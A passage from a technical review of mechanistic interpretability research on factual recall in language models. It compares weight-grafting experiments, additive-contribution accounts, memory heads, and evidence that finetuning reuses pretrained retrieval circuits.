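| First actor's name and last token | Full or nearly full finetuned performance in all four models |
| Last token only | 53 per cent in Gemma, against 100 per cent for the fully finetuned model; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
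| First actor's name only | 28 per cent in GPT-2 XL, which had the strongest enrichment pathway |
| Everything except the name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |
| Everything except the last token | Near zero in three models, much higher in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except the name | Better than the last token alone in every model but Gemma |

Together, the name and the last token account for almost all of the models' gain from finetuning, and the gain disappears without both of them. This is good evidence that the two positions matter. It also confirms part of the enrichment view, because adding finetuned weights at the name raises Gemma from 53 per cent to nearly its full score.

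In Gemma, finetuned weights at the last token could find the co-star in about half of the cases, even though the pretrained model had processed the name. This is the important result for the recall pathway. Nief and colleagues describe either pathway alone as sufficient in some cases, but those cases are limited. In the three models other than GPT-2 XL, finetuned weights at every position except the last achieved almost nothing, which suggests that enrichment did little in those models without finetuned weights at the last token to read it out.

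Five randomly chosen examples of Gemma's last-token graft show how lenient the top-5 measure can be. The right name ranked first once, second once, fourth once, fifth once and outside the top ten once. In the fifth-place case, the right name, "Uta", had a probability of 0.8 per cent, while "John" had 90 per cent. If these examples are typical, the recall pathway often raises the right name into the top five without making it the model's answer. "John", "Stephen" and "Elle" appear in several of the five lists, so the graft probably makes some names more likely whatever the prompt. But that effect is unlikely to explain the 53 per cent result across a thousand different pairs.

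The last token might also matter only because it is part of the relation. The prompt "starred in a movie with" ends in a preposition that belongs to the relation, so the model could be retrieving the co-star at the relation rather than at the end of the prompt. The question prompt separates these possibilities because its last token, "named", is not part of the relation. The last token was again responsible for retrieval in that prompt.

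The pattern was similar on all three datasets, including the one with invented actors. Pretraining could hardly have taught the model facts about people who do not exist, so the recall pathway seems to require only a vector that identifies the name, even when the subject is unfamiliar.

How heavily the models were trained also affected the results. The first models were forgetting other material, so the researchers trained a second set with a learning rate ten times lower, no weight decay and extra examples of ordinary web text and film reviews. Both pathways remained, but each was weaker without the other. The high scores for single pathways may therefore be partly due to heavy training on a narrow set of facts.

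### Knowing the task and knowing the fact

Grafting finetuned weights into a pretrained model transfers both the new facts and the form of the task. To separate the two, Nief and colleagues compared models that had learned the same task but different facts.

One comparison uses the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A model trained only on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" may be unable to name Herzog when the prompt starts with Cage. The researchers trained one model on a single direction of each pair and another on both directions. Both models were trained on the same names in the same kinds of sentence, so they differed mainly in the reversed fact. The researchers then grafted parts of the two-way model into the one-way model at the last token.

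In Gemma and Llama, grafting the output projection and the feedforward networks recovered nearly as much accuracy as grafting the whole attention mechanism and the feedforward networks. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Leaving out the output projection lowered top-5 accuracy by 29 per cent in Gemma and 41 per cent in Llama. Good performance also required both feedforward matrices, the one that reads from the residual stream and the one that writes to it, although the researchers had expected one to matter more. Each matrix recovered some accuracy when combined with the output projection.

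They interpret this to mean that finetuning changes the output projection so that it triggers the right memory in the late feedforward networks, which then promote the co-star's name. This resembles the account in which a late feedforward network in GPT-2 small turns "France" into "Paris", except that here the network must supply the particular answer rather than only favour a class of answers.

A last-token graft tests only part of the attention mechanism. The keys and values at the subject still come from the other model, and the grafted key and value matrices act only on the last token's own vector. So of the attention weights, only the grafted queries and output projection can change how attention moves information from the subject to the last token. The result shows that changes to the queries add little once the model has learned the task, but it leaves open whether new value matrices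 at the subject would help.

Each head in a layer has its own slice of the output projection matrix, and the researchers grafted all the slices at once. A few heads may therefore account for the whole effect, or hundreds may share it. The graft also doesn't show whether the projection triggers recall in the feedforward networks or writes part of the answer itself.

Another experiment combined parts of three models. The base was a pretrained model that had not been trained on any of the invented facts. The task model was trained on text of the same form about other people and films, and the relation model was trained on the facts in the test. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, the researchers used the task model's attention with the relation model's output projection and feedforward networks. At the first actor's name, they used only parts of the task model.

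This hybrid reached a top-5 accuracy of 63 per cent in Gemma and 34 per cent in Llama when it used the task model's attention at the name. None of the weights used at the name had been trained on the tested facts, so the co-star could only have come from the relation model's weights at the last token. This is the clearest evidence for the recall pathway. The task model's attention at the name helped, but its feedforward networks there added almost nothing. A plausible reason is that attention combines the parts of a name, as it did for the athletes in Pythia, and that training on the task makes the combined name easier for the last token to use.

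These results differ from those of Geva and colleagues, who found that blocking attention hurt recall more than blocking feedforward networks. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to their method, which does not delete earlier computation. The facts also differ, since Geva and colleagues tested facts from pretraining, whereas the grafts isolate facts from finetuning in a model that already has suitable attention for the task. A model can need attention to produce the answer even if finetuning stores little of the new fact there.

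### Why GPT-2 XL is different

GPT-2 XL retrieved 28 per cent of the co-stars when finetuned weights were used only on the first actor's name, and its recall pathway was weak. It was also the only model that did well when finetuned weights were used on every token except the last. In this model, pretrained weights at the last token could often read out a fact that finetuned weights had added to the residual stream at earlier tokens.

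This exception matters because Meng and colleagues found the early site in GPT-2 XL, which is also one of the two models in which Geva and colleagues described enrichment. The view that facts gather at the subject may be prominent partly because these studies used a model that is unusually good at gathering them there. Later researchers found an early site in other model families, so enrichment also occurs outside GPT-2 XL, though the balance between the pathways may be peculiar to that model.

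Nief and colleagues suggest that depth strengthens enrichment and that newer attention mechanisms strengthen recall. Four models are too few to separate these explanations, because the two with a strong recall pathway, Gemma and Llama, are both the newest and the shallowest. They also differ from the others in their activation functions, normalisation and training data. Gemma had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, which may have improved its handling of questions.

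GPT-2 XL and Pythia also improved a lot when the tokens between the name and the last token received finetuned weights along with the last token. This is probably because the model can also retrieve the co-star at tokens such as "starred" or "movie" and then move it to the last token. Late retrieval may therefore happen at any token after the name. The researchers did not pursue this route.

### Twenty articles about real films

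Templates are a weak substitute for ordinary text, so the researchers also finetuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, and on five machine-written rephrasings of each article. Grafting the first entity and the last token again recovered nearly all of the finetuned performance, and grafting everything else left the model at its pretrained level. Each pathway alone recovered less than it had on the synthetic films, so the researchers reported top-50 accuracy alongside top-5 to show these weaker effects.

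This supports the claim that both positions matter outside the templates, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that recall alone is enough. The test is very small, with only twenty articles, and some information about the films may have reached the model before their release.

Nief and colleagues name several other limits. They tried only a fraction of the possible grafts, and parts of the model may cancel each other's effects in ways that their grafts miss. A model may also contain a fact without ranking it among its top tokens. They located the components that matter but did not determine what they compute. Their early version reports no error bars, so small differences between grafts are weak evidence. The argument rests on much larger differences, such as near zero versus nearly full performance.

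### Where finetuning changes the weights most

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can judge which questions it is able to answer. It compares the weight changes from two kinds of training. Training on factual answers changed the shallow to middle layers more, while training on the judgement "Can you answer this question correctly?" changed mainly the late layers. If late feedforward networks retrieve the new facts, one might instead expect training on factual answers to change the late layers most.

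The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Fu and colleagues measured how much the weights changed, but a large change may not affect the answer to a particular question. The grafting experiments tested which changed weights could produce the answer, however small the change. A small change to a late feedforward network could be enough to link one actor to another, while larger changes in earlier layers adapt the model to the style of the training text.

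The larger early changes could also come from the enrichment pathway. The grafts at the actor's name show that finetuning puts new facts there, and enrichment of older facts happens mostly in the early and middle layers. If so, the weight changes in Fu and colleagues reflect enrichment more than the other pathway.

The training material also differed. The models in Fu and colleagues' study, six from Qwen2.5 and one from LLaMA, answered between 20 and 74 per cent of the questions correctly before training. Finetuning on answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 53 to 60 per cent. Much of this training therefore involved facts that the models could already recall or at least guess, whereas the film facts were new by design.

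The findings would conflict if the finetuned late layers in the Qwen models were useless at the last token. A graft like those in Gemma could test this directly. Without that test, the weight changes are a reason to doubt that finetuning stores new facts only in late layers, but they are not evidence against a recall pathway.

### When finetuning teaches two answers

A model may also learn two incompatible answers to the same question. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 people, the training data contained two versions of the biography that differed only in a university or a company. Another 1,000 people had only one version. For comparison, they trained a clean model on the same people without the contradictory biographies. A typical test prompt was "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

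They turned the residual stream into vocabulary scores at each layer and measured the entropy of the resulting probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability and 1 when two tokens split it equally. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell at the same rate in the clean and the conflicted model until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling toward zero in the clean model but rose toward 1 in the conflicted model. The other three models, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B, also showed the conflict only in their final layers.

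Pham and colleagues infer that the model forms a prediction early and that the competing fact affects it only near the end. This is consistent with both late retrieval and enrichment. Both universities could be present in the vectors at "Niels Cavalli" from the middle layers onward, and the entropy at the last token would not reflect them until attention heads moved them there. The researchers also acknowledge that reading the stream as vocabulary scores is less reliable in early layers.

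They then tried to flip the model from one answer to the other by copying in the clean model's attention outputs at the last token. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for the best single layer and for 30 heads chosen from any layer, separately for each question. The real facts come from DynamicQA, a dataset of changing and disputed facts, and the researchers added contradictory versions of them.

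| Model | Best layer, invented people | 30 heads, invented people | Best layer, real facts | 30 heads, real facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4 | 68.1 | 14.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9 | 80.5 | 42.5 | 52.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5 | 97.8 | 30.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 | 92.1 | 27.4 | 35.4 |

In every model, the best layer was among the last few, so late attention strongly influences which answer the model gives. But this experiment patched activations between two models, so the objection that led to weight grafting applies here too. The clean model may have already retrieved the university at the person's name, and the patched attention output may carry that result. Grafting weights between the same two models could show whether the late layers retrieve the university or pass it along.

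The choice also depends on a fairly large group of heads. When Pham and colleagues copied only the five strongest heads of one layer, the best success rate on invented people fell to 10.8 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 31.8 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Comparing 30 heads with a single layer somewhat favours the 30 heads, since they could come from anywhere in the model.

Most of the selected heads supported both competing answers. In GPT-2 XL, an average of 13.4 of the 30 heads favoured only one answer when the facts were about invented people, and 10.6 did when the facts were real. In Llama, the averages were 7.5 and 5.0. A head that supports both universities may be promoting universities in general, which would help the model name a university but not choose between the two.

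The heads also varied from one question to the next. Five heads in GPT-2 XL and 24 in Qwen3-4B ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts. Copying these shared heads flipped only 4.7 per cent of the answers about invented people in GPT-2 XL and 51.5 per cent in Qwen3-4B. For real facts, the rates were 2.8 and 14.2 per cent. Pham and colleagues conclude that a dedicated conflict circuit is unlikely, and that separate circuits probably retrieve the competing facts, with the more active one determining the answer. They intervened only on attention, so they could not measure how much of that competition takes place in the late feedforward networks.

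## The view that many partial contributions add up to the answer

On the additive view, several components each raise the score of the right answer along with the scores of many wrong ones, and the model gives the right answer because all of them raise it. There may therefore be no single place where the model retrieves the answer, although research on both pathways described so far has tried to find one. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda set out this account in *Summing Up the Facts*, working mainly with Pythia 2.8B, the model that the Google DeepMind team used to study athletes.

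They call a computation additive if it meets three conditions. First, several components directly raise the right answer's logit above the average logit. Second, these components differ in kind, so each raises a different set of other tokens. Third, their effects add up on the right answer, even if no single component ranks it first.

Their toy example is a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. The model could memorise the multiples of 6. Alternatively, one circuit could add 1 to the score for "yes" when the number is even, and another could add 1 when it is divisible by 3. If "no" always scores 1.5, "yes" scores higher only when the number passes both tests.

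### Four kinds of contribution

Take the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some words are related to the subject, such as "Rome", and others fit the relation, such as "Spain". "Italy" belongs to both groups. The researchers sorted the heads by splitting direct logit attribution by source token. The share that comes from position $j$ is

$$\text{DLA}^{l,h}_j(\text{Italy}) = a_{ij}\, x_j^l\, W_V W_O\, W_U[\text{Italy}]$$

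where $i$ is the last token and the normalisation is held fixed. They averaged these shares over prompts with the same relation. If the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens, they called the head a subject head. If the reverse was true, they called it a relation head. The rest are mixed heads. They acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

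**Subject heads** extract facts from the enriched subject, whether or not those facts are relevant to the prompt. For example, a head that extracts sports still raises the model's score for "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". L16H20, which the Google DeepMind team found very effective at reading out an athlete's sport, is a subject head.

**Relation heads** raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation, largely regardless of the subject. Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes did not reduce performance on average.

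**Mixed heads** add to the answer's logit from both the subject and the relation. On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head L22H15 adds 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from the subject and 1.03 from the relation, for a total of 1.43. It adds slightly more to "games" from the relation (1.08), but less in total (1.35).

Feedforward networks at the last token also raise the scores of many different answers that fit the relation. For a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, the tokens they raised most included "Niger", "Georgia" and "Zimbabwe". Lv and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, a constant push toward capitals.

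Splitting a head's output by source token shows which positions the head reads from, but the information at those positions may have come from elsewhere. On the Colosseum prompt, the part of L23H22's output that came from the relation's tokens ranked "Italy" first. When the researchers stopped the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject, "Italy" fell to 16th. Some of the relation's apparent contribution was therefore information about the Colosseum that earlier heads had moved to the relation's tokens. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, even a relation head could favour the right sport for this reason.

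### A worked example

The logits in this table are invented to show how the four kinds of contribution could together produce "Italy" even though none of them ranks it first.

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain | Egypt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Feedforward networks | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
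| Sum | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

If the other contributions stay the same, "Italy" still has the highest score after any one row is removed. Without both the relation heads and the feedforward networks, "Rome" leads by 5.0 to 4.2. Without both the subject heads and the mixed heads, "Spain" and "Egypt" score higher than "Italy".

The wrong answer chosen for comparison also determines which components seem to matter. "Italy" scores 2.7 higher than "Spain"; the subject heads contribute 1.9 of that margin, and the relation heads slightly reduce it. "Italy" scores 1.9 higher than "Rome", but here the relation heads contribute 1.4 and the subject heads reduce the margin. *Summing Up the Facts* criticises earlier circuit research for comparing only answers of the same type, which leaves out how the model selects that type.

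### How well the account fits

Across the dataset's 106 prompts, which covered ten relations, subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and feedforward networks 30 per cent. These figures leave out several components that lower that logit.

The researchers also cut each group's direct path to the logits, which prevents later components from compensating as they can in ordinary ablation. The loss rose in every case, so all four groups matter, but their relative importance depends on the relation. Cutting the relation heads raised the loss by 710 per cent for the country of a landmark but by only 11 per cent for the main nutrient in a food.

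Geva and colleagues argue that the heads pick out the property that the relation specifies, and this is the main point the additive account disputes. In the additive account, subject heads extract much the same properties whatever the relation, and other components make countries or sports more likely as answers. Chughtai and his co-authors did find heads that attend more to the subject when the prompt is about a suitable property, but only a handful.

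Newer models may rely more on selection. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that changing the relation greatly altered which heads attended to the subject, while changing the year in the question had much less effect. The heads most sensitive to the relation also helped produce the right answer. Their outputs still add up in the residual stream, but the relation partly determines what each head contributes, so the contributions are less independent than the additive account suggests.

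The account may also fit some relations better than others. Relations about countries and sports have a limited set of common answers, which relation heads and feedforward networks can raise together. The account is harder to apply to "starred in a movie with", where almost any actor could be the answer. In the grafting experiments on Gemma, the late feedforward networks seemed to help supply the particular name, rather than only favoring actors in general.

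### Steep and flat rankings of heads

Researchers often support a claim about a small set of heads by ranking all heads by their contribution. The first few heads may supply most of the total, or the contributions may shrink so slowly that any cut-off is arbitrary. The additive view allows both patterns, since four kinds of contribution could come from four heads or four hundred.

In the athlete study, the contributions were concentrated in a few heads, but the task increased that concentration. The classifier built from L16H20 had only three sports to choose from, so the experimenters had already narrowed the answer to sports, which relation heads would otherwise help to do. On the open prompt "plays the sport of", the ten heads with the largest contributions were seven mixed heads, two subject heads and one relation head. Cutting the direct paths of all the subject heads raised the loss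 by only 17 per cent.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) gives an example of a flat ranking from outside factual recall. The study looked for heads that cause sign errors in mathematics. The best single head had less than 7 per cent of the combined effect of the feedforward networks, and ablating it corrected no errors. In Gemma, a ranking by direct contribution would have missed the late heads, which had no direct effect on the logits but changed the result through later feedforward networks when ablated.

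The shape of the ranking may also depend on the question. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* reports that the range of possible answers to a relation predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads. A steep ranking for questions about capitals is therefore weak evidence about the ranking for questions about film casts.

Heads that lower the correct answer's logit make percentages hard to interpret. Suppose the helpful heads add 10 to the logit, the harmful ones subtract 4, and the top five heads contribute 5 of that 10. Those five supply 83 per cent of the net total of 6, but only half of the positive contributions.

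Even a head near the top of the ranking can raise wrong answers. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, L26H8 raises "France" by 1.90 but "French" and "Paris" by slightly more. On the same question about the Taj Mahal, its top token is "Paris". To show that such a head carries the answer, a researcher has to report which other tokens it raises, and on which prompts.

### Heads that favour memory over the prompt

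Earlier research seemed to find single heads with a large influence on recall. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and asked for the capital of Poland. The model could repeat "London" or recall "Warsaw". The researchers scored each head by how much it favoured the memorised city over the one in the prompt. They called heads with a high score "memory heads" and heads that favoured the city in the prompt "in-context heads".

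In Pythia 1.4B, multiplying the value vectors of one memory head (head 7 of layer 15) by −0.7 changed the model's answers across 62,992 prompts. The share that repeated the false city in the prompt rose from 26 to 86 per cent, and the share that gave the true capital fell from 43 to 4 per cent. Strengthening the head raised the share of true answers only to 50 per cent.

This is a large effect for one head out of 384. But a negative multiplier reverses the head's output rather than just removing it, so the result doesn't show how much recall normally depends on the head. The effect also depended on the subject matter. The head mostly promotes geographical words, and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields, where both kinds of answer became less common.

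Like any logit difference, the score doesn't show whether a head raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London". Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested which of these happens in heads that other researchers had linked to factual answers. They used GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, with prompts that stated a falsehood and then began the same sentence again.

When researchers multiplied two GPT-2 heads' attention to the false answer by ten, the number of true answers rose from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. But when they replaced the falsehood in each prompt with the truth, strengthening the heads reduced correct answers to below 70 per cent in both models. The heads therefore appear to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied statement is true.

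Many of the original prompts also revealed the answer. In 62 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, it was in the subject's name. When the heads were strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71 per cent of these prompts but to only 23 per cent of the others. Much of the apparent recall was probably copying from a different part of the prompt. Pythia 6.9B depended less on such hints.

Campregher and colleagues did not test the head that Yu and colleagues had reversed, so its role is still unclear. Its geographical vocabulary suggests that it contributes to recall. But reversing a head that suppresses copying would also make the model repeat "London", and that role would explain why strengthening the head did so little to promote "Warsaw".

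A head's average effect can also hide its role. In Pythia 6.9B, L24H5 has an average effect close to zero, but it favours the copied answer for locations and the true answer for languages. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found similar reversals in Gemma 2B, where two of the four most influential heads had the opposite effect when the false claim came in a persuasive passage instead of a single sentence. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from these reversals that the division into memory and context heads does not generalise well.

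Li and colleagues also found that the effects of helpful interventions do not simply add up. Intervening on the best component raised the probability of the desired answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and intervening on the best three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the best ten raised it only to 0.14. The residual stream sums the components' outputs, but changing an early component's output also changes the input to later ones.

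### Heads across a whole model

Later research moved from single heads to large groups. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They traced each answer backwards through the model to give every head a relevance score. They compared the scores on questions with a false passage, which the model repeated, and questions with no passage, where it had to recall the answer. They classified the 100 heads most relevant in the first condition relative to the second as in-context heads, and the 100 with the strongest opposite pattern as parametric heads.

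In all three models, in-context heads were concentrated in the middle layers and parametric heads in the early and late layers. The researchers suggest that the early parametric heads enrich the question and the late ones help extract the answer. In Llama, removing 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered performance by 14 to 64 per cent, depending on the setting. Removing 100 lowered it by 44 to 69 per cent, while removing random heads had little effect.

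They also tested whether parametric heads carry facts about a person. They took the outputs of 50 such heads from a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. In Llama, the first person's details then appeared in the answer with a recall score of 39 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for random heads.

This is good evidence that the group carries facts, but the researchers chose the number 100. The scores form a continuous range, and many heads in between have no clear specialism. The method also discards negative relevance, so it provides little information about heads that make the answer less likely. Without the base models for comparison, the atlas can't show whether instruction tuning created this arrangement or left it unchanged.

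In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the attention heads of OLMo-7B through 40 snapshots of pretraining. They traced which heads contributed to each predicted token and gave each active head one of four roles. General heads contribute to tokens throughout the sentence, entity heads to subjects and answers, relation-answer heads to the answers for a whole relation, and answer-specific heads only to the answers for particular facts.

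The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, which doesn't suggest a small set, at least across many facts. The number of answer-specific heads rose from 11 to 99, and these were the least stable. They kept their role from one snapshot to the next only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for general heads. Feedforward networks looked more stable, but perhaps only because the researchers treated each layer's whole network as one component and used a higher threshold.

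The answer-specific heads at the last snapshot before the final model had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the final model. Two sets of 99 heads with that overlap would share 33. However, training continued from 838 billion tokens at the snapshot to 2.7 trillion at the end, so roles had plenty of time to change. Some heads may also have changed role only because they crossed a fixed threshold. Finetuning is usually far shorter than this stretch of pretraining, so many more heads may keep their roles.

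## The view that finetuning reuses the recall machinery of the pretrained model

On the reuse view, finetuning may add new facts to a model's weights or change the style of its answers, but the components that retrieve and output an answer come from pretraining. A finetuned model could inherit enrichment, retrieval at the last token and the summing of many contributions.

The weaker version of this claim is that the same layers and heads matter before and after finetuning. The stronger version is that they also perform the same function, so a layer or head with its pretrained weights could process a fact that the model learned only during finetuning. Comparisons between base models and their finetuned versions mostly test the weaker version, while experiments that teach new facts can test the stronger one.

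### The same heads in four models

Early evidence for reuse comes from a task that involves no stored facts. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B prompts that listed which object was in each of seven boxes and then asked about one box. They found 72 attention heads that were enough for the model to do the task as well as before, even when they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages. They then kept only those 72 heads in three finetuned versions of the model.

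| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | None | 66 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices (LoRA) | 82 per cent | 73 per cent |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82 per cent | 72 per cent |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero, so the original heads still matter, but they explain only part of the improvement. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy by 16 points, and the original heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues traced the circuits in the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original circuit. Finetuning had strengthened the original circuit and added about a hundred heads.

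### Causal tracing before and after instruction tuning

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested stored facts more directly. They compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with two finetuned versions of each, one with supervised finetuning only and one that had gone through full instruction tuning. Each prompt gave four worked examples and then a statement for the model to judge as TRUE or FALSE. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France".

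The researchers patched vectors from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and position at a time, and scored each patch by the resulting preference for "TRUE":

$$M_i^l = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

Du and colleagues averaged the results over many pairs to map where a copied vector makes the false statement look true. The strong effects were at the subject, the object and the last token. They then correlated each base model's map with the maps of the models finetuned from it, using seven datasets covering city locations, number comparisons, Spanish vocabulary and statements taken from the finetuning data itself.

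The correlation was above 0.96 in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception, at −0.08, was the supervised version of Mistral on negated statements about Spanish words. That model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78 per cent even on false statements, so copying almost anything into the run seemed to work.

These correlations make the evidence for reuse look stronger than it is, for three reasons. The prompt already contains the object, "France", so the model only has to check a fact, not produce one. Before computing the correlations, the researchers also divided the range of scores into 20 equal bins and set every score in the lower ten to zero, which hides any differences among the weaker effects. Finally, individual cells of the maps still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

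The third reason is the design of the prompts. At the start of the model, the two runs differ only at the subject's tokens, and at the end, only the last token can affect the answer. The map of any model that can do the task must therefore lead from the subject to the last token. Correlating the maps of Llama and Mistral, which were trained separately, would show how much of the similarity comes from the task alone.

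Copying vectors between models reveals more about what the parts do. Vectors copied from a base model into its finetuned descendant almost always restored the preference for "TRUE", but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the finetuned models can still use the base model's representations of facts but have also developed new ones. This is good evidence that the old machinery keeps working, though it also means that the vectors' contents can change while the maps stay nearly identical.

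The same study found that instruction tuning changes how a model represents refusal much more than how it represents truth. In Llama, a direction that separates true from false statements in the base model steered the instruction-tuned model about as well as that model's own direction. But adding the base model's refusal direction made the instruction-tuned model refuse only 8 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 100 per cent when its own was added. The similarity in how the two models handle truth is therefore not just a result of instruction tuning leaving every representation unchanged. Du and colleagues also cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model could reconstruct the activations of its chat version.

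### Retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B

A map of whole vectors cannot show whether finetuning reuses the same heads. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared individual heads in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They mainly studied a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one, so they had to separate the heads that carry the user's opinion from the heads that retrieve an answer.

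The researchers used multiple-choice science questions. For the retrieval heads, they swapped the letters of the correct choice and a wrong one, for example moving the right answer from D to B. They then copied one head's output at the last token from the original run into the swapped run and measured how far the model returned to the old letter. The heads with large effects were mostly in layer 17 and later. For the opinion heads, they copied a head's output from a run without an opinion into a run with one, and looked at earlier layers.

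An appendix repeats both tests on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Comparison of base and instruction-tuned model | Late retrieval heads | Early opinion heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 9 | 7 |
| Correlation between the heads' effects | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Slope of instruction-tuned effects on base effects | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, base | 0.12 | 0.05 |
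| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, instruction-tuned | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A slope of 1 means that the effects have kept their size. The effects of the opinion heads more than doubled, which shows that the test can detect a change in a head. It found almost no change in the retrieval heads. This is the best evidence that instruction tuning leaves late heads unchanged.

However, these heads retrieve only the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The text of the right answer is already in the prompt, and the model may have recognised it before the late heads fetch its letter. Producing an answer such as "Paris" without a list of choices could depend on other heads. Chen and colleagues also compared the heads only on questions that both models answered correctly when no opinion was present. If instruction tuning had damaged the retrieval of some facts, the comparison would have excluded those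 questions.

### Unequal recall from related models

Such damage does occur. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of 100 places and accepted answers within 5 per cent of the true value. They sampled 8 to 12 answers for each place and scored the most common one. To rule out an effect of the chat format, they also gave the instruction-tuned models the same unfinished sentences as the base models.

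| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, same type of prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 per cent | 66 per cent |

The scores are slightly too high because the researchers chose each model's best wording on the same 100 questions they used to score it, but that cannot explain a gap of 30 or 40 points. The two generations of Gemma also differ sharply at the same size, so the loss seems to depend on the particular finetuning run. In the larger Gemma 3 model, the right answer appeared in at least one sample for 95 per cent of questions before instruction tuning and for 69 per cent after it. Khalil and Mourad believe that the tuned model has forgotten facts, but it might still store them and fail to retrieve them.

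Neither Du and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues traced the Gemma 3 models, so these results do not contradict theirs, but they limit what a similar map can establish. A retrieval head could attend to the same place with the same strength in both models and still produce a worse answer in one, because the vector it reads has changed. Tracing open recall in a pair like Gemma 3 27B, including on questions that only the base model answers correctly, would be a much harder test of the reuse view than any comparison so far.

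### Extractive structures for new facts

Every retrieval head could survive instruction tuning intact without serving the facts that a model learns in finetuning. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) used conclusions that the finetuning text never stated to test whether they do. A model that has learned "John Doe lives in Tokyo" should complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". The finetuning text does not mention languages, so the model must rely on something from pretraining to get from Tokyo to Japanese.

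Feng and colleagues divide the components involved into three groups, where a component is a feedforward network or an attention head at a particular layer and token position. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components process the prompt to give the informative components a suitable input, such as a vector for "John Doe". Downstream components turn the resulting output, "Tokyo", into the answer.

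Each group has its own score. Let $R$ be the log probability of the right answer in the pretrained model. The informative score of a component $C$ is the gain from giving that component alone its finetuned weights $W'_C$:

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

The downstream score leaves the component's pretrained weights $W_C$ in place and gives it the input $z'_C$ that it would receive in the finetuned model:

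$$D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R$$

where $f_C$ is the component's computation and $y_C$ its output. A high score means that a pretrained part can already make use of the new fact once the fact reaches it, which is exactly what the stronger version of the reuse view predicts. The upstream score measures how much more a component's output matters once the later layers have their finetuned weights. The researchers computed approximations of all three scores from gradients, so the scores are better at suggesting where to look than at measuring exact effects.

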